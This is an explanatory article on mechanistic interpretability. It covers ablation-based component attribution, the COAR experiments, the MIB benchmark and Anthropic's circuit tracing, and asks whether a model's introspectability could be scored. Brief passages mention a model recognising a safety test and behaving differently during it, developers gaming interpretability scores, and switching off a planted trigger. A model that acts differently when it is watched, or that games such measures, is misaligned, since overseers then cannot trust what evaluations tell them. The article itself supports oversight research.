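# Tracing an AI model's behaviour to its components and scoring how introspectable the model is

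## What it means to trace behaviour to parts of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on billions of numbers. Developers design the training process that sets these numbers, but don't choose them directly. Someone can read them all and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), people understand how a network reaches its decisions when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or helps them with another practical aim, such as controlling it more precisely.

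Much of this work is attribution, which means crediting an output to particular parts of the model. If attribution works well for some models and badly for others, a score for the difference would be useful. Such a score would measure what we can call introspectability, the degree to which examining a model's internals can account for its behaviour. Researchers have no established scale for this, only partial measures that each capture one aspect.

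Testing a model from the outside cannot show how it produces its answers, because two models can give identical answers but compute them differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that one model may rely on a robust rule and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave differently during it.

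### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the list for the last word comes to include information about earlier words. A block of neurons then works on each position separately. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the list it receives.

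Neither the heads nor the neurons overwrite the list. They add their results to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer it comes to:

final state = starting list for the token + everything the attention heads added + everything the neurons added

The model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

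This sum makes tracing look feasible because it splits the final state into contributions from identifiable parts. But what a late head adds depends on what earlier parts have added to the stream, so removing one term changes others too. The equation also leaves out some rescaling steps between layers.

### Components, features and circuits

A component is any identifiable internal part of a model, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a learned feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to trace behaviour to single neurons. A common hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share them. Attention heads also mix unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts.

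Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's internal activity that each appear to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of its concept, and that altering the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A feature can pass both tests without being the only part of the model that represents its concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also contribute to refusal.

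A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the source of a particular behaviour. They have mapped one for the Mary-and-John sentence in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Three heads in this circuit, called "name movers", help the model output the correct name.

The basic test of any such claim is ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its activity with something else, and seeing how the output changes. Component attribution assigns each component a number for its contribution to a given output. The simplest way to get that number is by ablation:

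score of a component = output measure in the normal run − output measure with the component replaced

The output measure might be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A large positive score then means that the model's preference for "Mary" depended on that component.

The formula does not specify the replacement value. Researchers use zero, the component's average activity over many texts, or its activity on a nearly identical sentence with a different answer. None of these choices is neutral. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not regard zero as a principled choice unless the component is normally at zero. Averages can also mislead. If the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, the average is the centre, a state the pair never occupies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat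 the options as different doses of one intervention. Using activity from the sentence with a different answer completely inverts the component's signal, while using zero or the average removes an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Two teams can therefore publish different scores for the same head because they chose different replacements, even if neither made a mistake.

### Attribution to words, to training data and to components

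Researchers attribute a model's outputs to its inputs and training data as well as to its components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares component attribution with input attribution, which scores the words in the prompt, and data attribution, which scores the examples in the training set. The three share many techniques, such as removing something and observing how the output changes, or calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes. Removing a training example takes the most work because the model has to be trained again, so most practical data attribution methods approximate the effect of retraining.

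Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a candidate. Input attribution could show which phrases in the application influenced the decision. Data attribution could identify the past decisions from which the model learned to react to those phrases. Component attribution could identify the attention heads or neurons that computed the decision. These methods may not agree. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that word-level scores show no reliance on a sensitive attribute while component scores identify neurons that encode a biased pattern.

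Only component attribution is directly relevant to introspectability. A score for an input word doesn't show what the model did with that word, and data attribution doesn't examine the model's internal computation at all.

### When two parts do the same job

Scoring parts by removing them one at a time can miss parts that the output depends on. If a model has only two parts, A and B, both equal to 1, and its output is the larger of the two, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Both parts therefore score zero, even though removing them together drops the output to zero.

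The table compares this rule with two others. The entries are the drop in output after each removal.

| Output rule | Normal output | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of removing each part separately add up to the output only under the sum rule. Under the smaller-of-two rule, they add up to twice the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the larger-of-two rule an OR gate, the sum an ADDER gate and the smaller-of-two rule an AND gate. They prove that removal alone cannot recover a complete OR gate. Starting with both parts off and switching one back on can recover it, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 and each part scores 1. But this procedure misses AND gates, where restoring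 a single part does nothing. Chen and colleagues run both procedures and combine the results.

Another remedy, the Shapley value from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts. It gives A and B one half each, which seems fair. But computing it exactly requires running the model for every combination, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10^43 combinations, so in practice researchers have to approximate the value.

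Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In the standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. When Mueller applied the example to neural networks in 2024, nobody had yet demonstrated such exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Researchers had instead seen backup, where a second part makes up for the loss of the first. The best-known case is the name movers in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's normal margin for "Mary" is 2.57 and that removing all three name movers shifts it by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate, and removing them along with the three does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together.

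Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by scoring every head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking the heads by how much their scores increase. This ranking scores 0.94 at identifying the eight backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examines only the intact model scores 0.67. However, the ranking requires the analyst to already know which heads to remove.

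Researchers dispute whether the backups are really dormant. Ahmad and colleagues studied four newer models on true-or-false questions and found that most of the parts that seem to activate after a removal were already coupled to the main signal, usually opposing it. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens in proportion. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way. In the toy model, if B always subtracts half of what A adds, removing A lowers the output by 0.5 instead of 1, even though nothing has switched on. Under either explanation, the removal score understates the removed part's own contribution.

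Redundancy also makes the result depend on the order in which parts are removed. An analyst who prunes parts one by one may remove A first, see no change, and then find B indispensable. Starting with B would leave A in the circuit instead. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, so some disagreement between competent analysts is to be expected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* lists multiple error-free circuits among the field's open problems.

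### Two meanings of "introspectable"

"Introspectable" can mean that outsiders can examine a model or that the model can report on itself. *Looking Inward (2024)* contrasts the two. In interpretability research, humans or a second model study a model's internals. With an introspective model, people could simply ask it about its objectives or likely behaviour, and it would answer with self-reports, which are statements about its own internal states or learned behaviours.

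A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI (2025)* reserves the term "introspection" for a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. A model that infers something about itself from its own visible text, as any reader could, is not introspecting by this definition. Some models explain their own internals better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect? (2026)* attributes this to architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, while a different model would first need a translation.

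A model can be traceable without being able to describe itself, and vice versa. An image classifier that cannot produce a word might have perfectly traceable workings, while a chatbot might describe itself fluently in terms that nobody can match to anything inside it. Introspectability is the degree to which examining a model's internals accounts for its behaviour, so it concerns what an outside examiner can find. Experiments on self-report provide a different kind of evidence.

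### What a usable score would need

A score for introspectability would first have to be repeatable, meaning that two competent assessors of the same model should get nearly the same number. This can be hard to achieve because the choice of replacement, the order of pruning and even the random seed can all change which parts appear important.

The score would also need to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For an explanation of a model, validity is mainly a matter of faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches the computation the model performs. An unfaithful explanation can still persuade readers. Even careful causal tests can give conflicting results. Barez and colleagues define a part's necessity as the share of performance lost when the part is removed, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when only that part is kept. In the larger-of-two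 model, A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so it would count as irrelevant under a score based on necessity and as the whole explanation under one based on sufficiency.

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the one behaviour it describes. This figure doesn't apply to the model's other behaviours, and researchers often report the examples on which their method worked.

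Results are hard to compare across models because one team counts attention heads, another neurons and another learned features. Percentage scores are also hard to compare because they can depend on the type of ablation used. For one common score, researchers replace part of a model's activity with a reconstruction built from the explanation, then calculate how much of the damage from ablation the reconstruction avoids. In an invented example, the model's prediction error is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 85% of the damage if ablation raises the error to 5, but 96% if a harsher ablation raises it to 10.

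The freedom to choose the ablation, the prompts and the threshold for a meaningful effect matters more once something depends on the result, because a developer could use it to raise the score without changing the model. If the score resists gaming, a developer should not be able to raise it without making the model easier to account for. Fixing those choices in advance would help, though a developer might then train the model to score well on that particular test without making it easier to account for.

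### Rankings and quantities

Even a score that met all these conditions might only rank models. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, shows that one model ranks above another but not by how much. On an interval scale, the gaps between scores are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it can show that one model took twice as long to train as another.

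Treating a ranking as a quantity can reverse a conclusion. Suppose model A scores 1 and 9 on two tests and model B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the scores only rank the models on each test, taking their square roots loses no information, because every comparison within a test stays the same. But the averages become 2 for A and about 2.12 for B, which puts B ahead.

Coverage comes closest to a true quantity, since zero means that the explanation accounts for nothing and 80% is twice 40%. This holds only while the behaviours, the type of ablation and the measure of error stay fixed. One model may be easier to trace when it recalls facts and another when it does arithmetic, so there may be no overall ranking until someone decides how much each behaviour counts. Perrier classes interpretability as an attribute that no instrument measures directly, so assessors would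 have to infer it from several indicators, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers.

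## Scoring parts by removing them in the COAR experiments

Good component scores should predict what a model will do after an untried removal. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, included this requirement in their definition of component attribution. Every component gets a score, and the scores of the components still in place should add up to roughly the model's output. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), is an earlier result, and they tested it mostly on image classifiers that are small by current standards. It is still the clearest statement of component attribution as a prediction problem, because anyone can check the scores by removing more components.

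### The regression

COAR explains one example at a time, such as a single photograph. An analyst switches off a random subset of the components, runs the model on the example and records the output. After many thousands of runs with different subsets, a linear regression finds the scores that best fit the records:

predicted output = b + sum of the scores of the components still switched on

COAR chooses the constant b and the scores that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. For classifiers, the output is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. A positive margin means the model classifies the example correctly.

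Take an invented model with three components and four recorded runs:

| Switched off | Recorded margin |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 4 |

Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C, with b equal to 1, fit all four runs. C's negative score means it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. From these scores, the analyst can predict a margin of 6 with only C switched off, then test that prediction. Real records never fit this neatly, so the analyst uses regression to find the scores that fit best.

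Zhang and colleagues group COAR with two older methods that also fit a linear model to the effects of removing parts. LIME removes parts of the input, and datamodels remove training examples.

Shah and colleagues switched components off by setting their weights to zero. In the ResNets, which are image networks, each component was a filter (a small pattern detector). In the transformers, each component was a row of weights or a block of ten rows.

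| Model | Data | Components | Switched off in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, small images in 10 classes | about 2,300 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories, simple stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2, a small language model | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 |

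### How well the scores predicted new removals

The team then switched off new random subsets of the same size and compared the real outputs with the predictions. The average correlation was 0.74 for ResNet-18, 0.65 for ResNet-50, 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for Phi-2, where 1 is perfect. These are good results for a plain sum, but at a correlation of 0.65 the predictions account for only about 42% of the variation in the outputs. Predictions also got worse when more parts were removed. With 15% of ResNet-18 switched off instead of 10%, the correlation fell to 0.68.

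Four other methods did worse than COAR. The best of them on ResNet-50 removed each component on its own and added up the individual effects, which gave a correlation of 0.34. COAR had used far more runs, but that doesn't explain the gap, because it still did better with 20,000 runs, a fifth of its original number and fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove each filter separately.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ran a similar test on larger language models, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It scored how strongly each component influences later parts of the model. Cutting those connections did damage in nearly the order the scores predicted, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within layers. But the experiment cut off one component at a time, so it doesn't show whether adding the scores together would predict the effect of cutting off several at once.

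COAR's correlations measure how well a simple sum accounts for the effects of removing components, which is relevant to introspectability but isn't enough to score a model on it. On CIFAR-10, a one-layer network that classifies only 56% of images correctly reached 0.85, ahead of the far more accurate ResNet-18. The simpler network is plausibly easier to account for, but its components were neurons rather than filters. GPT-2 and Phi-2 differ in both task and component size, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.66 comes from the models themselves. A high correlation also doesn't show what a component does, so an analyst could predict the effect of every removal without knowing what a given filter detects.

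### Five kinds of edit

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to change models without retraining them. They compared each component's average score on a few target examples with its average on reference examples, then switched off the components whose averages differed most relative to the spread of the scores.

| Goal | Components switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified photograph | 3 of 22,720 | "Keyboard" became "ballpoint pen" |
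| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20% |
| Help the worst-served group in a bird dataset | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy for the group rose from 64% to 83% |
| Help the worst-served group in a dataset of faces | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy for the group rose from 47% to 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 of about 2,300 | Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 37% to 84% |
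| Resist misleading text placed in images | 300 of 82,944 | Accuracy on such images rose from 51% to 89% |

Side effects were mostly small. The researchers could fix every ImageNet validation error individually, with a median drop of 0.2% in training accuracy. The worst side effect in the table was a 5% drop in overall accuracy on the dataset of faces.

I think the edits are stronger evidence than the correlations, because a meaningless ranking of 22,720 filters would be unlikely to pick out eight that matter for fences and little else.

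The COAR experiments don't show that the behaviour is stored in the filters they switch off, because switching off a part can also block a behaviour that other parts produce. Researchers disagree about how much locating a behaviour helps with editing it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on language models found that locating a fact did not necessarily help to change it.

### What a sum leaves out

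A sum has no term for parts that can substitute for each other or that only work together. In the larger-of-two model, where either part is enough, a regression over all four on-off combinations gives each part a score of 0.5, so COAR can detect redundancy that single removals miss. But the regression also gives each part 0.5 under the smaller-of-two rule, where the output needs both parts, so the scores don't distinguish the two mechanisms. In both cases, every prediction is off by 0.25.

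The scores also depend on how many parts each run switches off. If each of two parts is off in 10% of runs, independently of the other, both are off in only 1%. The score then falls to 0.1 for parts that can replace each other and rises to 0.9 for parts that only work together. Shah and colleagues saw a related effect in ResNet-50, where scores from runs with 5% of filters off better predicted the effects of small removals, and scores from runs with 10% off better predicted the effects of large ones. They suggest that non-linear models, such as decision trees, might predict better than a sum of scores.

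In language models, interactions between components can cause them to be ranked in the wrong order. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups. Scored on their own, the backups got 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When the researchers held later components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the name movers got 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

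### Zeroing, halving and patching

Shah and colleagues halved the activity of ResNet-18's filters instead of zeroing it to see how much this choice affected the scores. The two methods gave very similar scores, and the scores from halving predicted the effects of zeroing.

In language models, scores can depend more on how components are removed. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes circuits for the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.2-1B that keep about 70% of the model's units. One circuit scored a perfect 1.00 on a test that used patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. The same circuit scored 0.35 when the activity was replaced with zeros. Another circuit's score fell from 0.89 to −0.35, and the negative score means the behaviour had reversed.

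### Cheaper approximations for language models

Patching needs a separate run for every component, or for every connection between components if the analyst wants that much detail. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

score ≈ (activity on the original prompt − activity on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a component's activity changes slightly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network in reverse, gives the gradients for all components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every connection in a model with two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

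Attribution patching's estimate fails when the output does not change at a steady rate with a component's activity. Suppose the output equals the activity up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activity is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching the component lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives the component a score of zero.

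Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect. Using more points takes more computation. One version moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and needs about five passes. Another moves the activity in each layer separately and needs about 60 passes in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small.

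Either way, the analyst estimates the effect of changing one component while leaving the others unchanged, so backups remain a problem. In the backup-head experiment by Gong and colleagues, a form of attribution patching was the best of the methods that used only the intact model.

### How MIB compares methods

Until recently, researchers mostly chose their own tasks and measures to test each new method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and measures. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

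Each method ranks a model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, patches everything else, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct answer. It repeats this for larger circuits until it has kept the whole model. At each size:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything patched) ÷ (full model's margin − margin with everything patched)

Suppose the full model's margin is 4, the margin with everything patched is −2, and the circuit's margin is 2.5. Faithfulness is then 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that reduce the margin. For example, a circuit with a margin of 7 would score 1.5.

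MIB summarizes the results for all sizes in two numbers. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, so overshooting raises it. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so overshooting counts as an error and 0 is best. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining what a model does, including what it does badly.

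The table gives CMD for methods that rank connections. The last column shows how well each method separated a known circuit's connections from the rest, in a model the team trained to contain that circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama 3.1, harder science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
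| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow to run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across both measures. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, even though the other methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to run it on fewer examples, and the effects of single removals may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. When attribution patching used average activity for ablation instead of activity from the altered prompt, its CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Some of that gap arises because the benchmark itself tests circuits with altered prompts.

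The known circuit is a useful check, but it comes from a model built for the purpose. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. So for ordinary models, MIB can show that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but not that the circuit is correct.

MIB's second track tests whether methods can find where a model represents a given concept, such as the carried digit in a sum. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders to rewrite a model's activity as a long list of features. On this track, those features did no better than plain neurons. A method that learned its features with the concept already specified did best.

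### Newer results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task built on MIB. One team averaged the scores from four methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 on the names task to 2.43, from 1.85 with integrated gradients over the inputs. Another team dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Its CMD matched or beat that of integrated gradients over the inputs on six of nine combinations of model and task, but was worse on Llama's multiple-choice questions, at 0.45 against 0.14. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks.

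The largest improvement came from learning the ranking of components directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts with equal scores for all components. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, patches the rest and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. The method ranked first on the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

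A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR far above 1 therefore means that the pruned models favour the right answer much more strongly than the original does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for allowing this and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from those circuits.

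Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR across MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, with 1 − CMD totalling 9.1 out of a possible 12 across the combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution.

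Taking interactions into account improved only slightly on plain removal. In a separate comparison on fifteen combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched a small circuit. JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions, averaged 0.65, and patching attention heads one at a time averaged 0.64. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes.

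The experiments also tested whether removing a circuit damaged performance on other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by integrated gradients disrupted the target task about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods on four of five tasks. On three of the five, though, it harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the target. The same heads often ranked near the top for different tasks, which suggests that many of them contribute to many tasks and are not specific to the behaviour under study.

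## Tracing single answers in Anthropic's language models

A circuit in the MIB benchmark is a list of parts that matter for a whole task, such as completing Mary-and-John sentences. It doesn't show what each part represents or how the model gets from one step to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for showing both, one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic developed, from October 2024.

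The researchers train a more readable replacement for the model's neurons and hold the attention patterns fixed. They then calculate how strongly each feature in the replacement influences later ones, prune the result and test it on the original model.

### A readable stand-in for the neurons

Circuit tracing replaces neurons, which often mix unrelated concepts, with learned features. The usual tool for learning features is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the model's activity h at one point and tries to reproduce it from a much longer list of numbers, z:

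z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activity of one feature, and the function f stops it from going below zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero. z is often at least 32 times as long as h, which encourages each feature to stand for a single concept (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

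A sparse autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point, but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder has the same design but predicts a block of neurons' output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones.

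Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept over several layers.

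Their largest replacements had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. They estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

### From the replacement to a graph

The replacement covers only the neurons and copies them imperfectly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between the neurons' actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each head reads from each position) and the rescaling steps between layers at their values from the original model's run.

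The result is a "local replacement model" that gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

Fixing these parts makes the influence of one feature on a later one a simple product:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over all paths from s to t that run through the residual stream and attention heads without passing through another feature. The influences on t add up exactly to its input. This calculation is exact within the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching only estimates effects.

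Calculating these influences for all the active features gives an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next tokens. Error nodes also feed into the graph but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. That typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. Researchers label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

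### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that push the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group both activate features that promote the word "Austin", and also promote the word directly. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use this shortcut together with the two-step route through Texas.

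These hypotheses are about the replacement model, so the researchers tested them by changing feature activity in the original model. To suppress a group of features, they set its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is stronger than switching it off.

| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas and "say Austin" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
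| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Suppress Texas features and activate California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Of the four results, the swap is the most convincing, because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the model gave it. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

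Some of the agreement between graphs and tests isn't evidence that the graphs are right. The researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. They also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which aren't forced to match the graph.

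### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes mark the places where an explanation runs out, which makes it possible to score a graph. Ameisen and colleagues first ignore the sign of each influence, then scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If A is the matrix of scaled connections, the total influence of each node on every other is:

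B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths with two connections, A³ covers paths with three, and so on.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that runs only through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt words rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

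The difference is easiest to see in a made-up graph with a single chain of features, where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error node.

| Features in the chain | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Completeness gives partial credit for every step. Replacement falls with each extra step, because an error anywhere breaks the path.

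One published graph built with the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt, so the two versions explained individual steps almost equally well but differed much more in replacement. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 connections with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If those lengths are typical, path length alone could account for most of the gap in replacement, since 0.80 to the power 2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is about 0.40.

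Pruning lowers the scores, because the nodes it removes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, about an acronym, to four sizes:

| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough for a person to understand therefore explains noticeably less than the full one. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams, such as the one for Dallas, because they omit necessary but dull features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

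### Why the scores don't rate a model

Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. Active features, attention patterns and errors differ between prompts, so a high score for the Dallas prompt is little evidence that another prompt would score well. Even similar prompts can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

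Averaging over many prompts would solve only part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores to compare replacement designs for the same model. Adding features to the transcoder raised the averages, although the model did not change. A developer who spent more on training the transcoder would therefore get a higher score without making the model more introspectable. Comparing two models would require at least the same prompts and a way to make their transcoders equally good.

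The scores also count a feature as explained even when nobody knows what it represents, so a graph made entirely of unreadable features could in principle score 1 on both measures. The scores don't drop when the graph leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns, because the method takes those patterns as given.

Features are hard to label even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature on every two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Judging from ordinary text examples, they thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. They expected labelling to be harder for less clear-cut concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

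### How much the graphs left out

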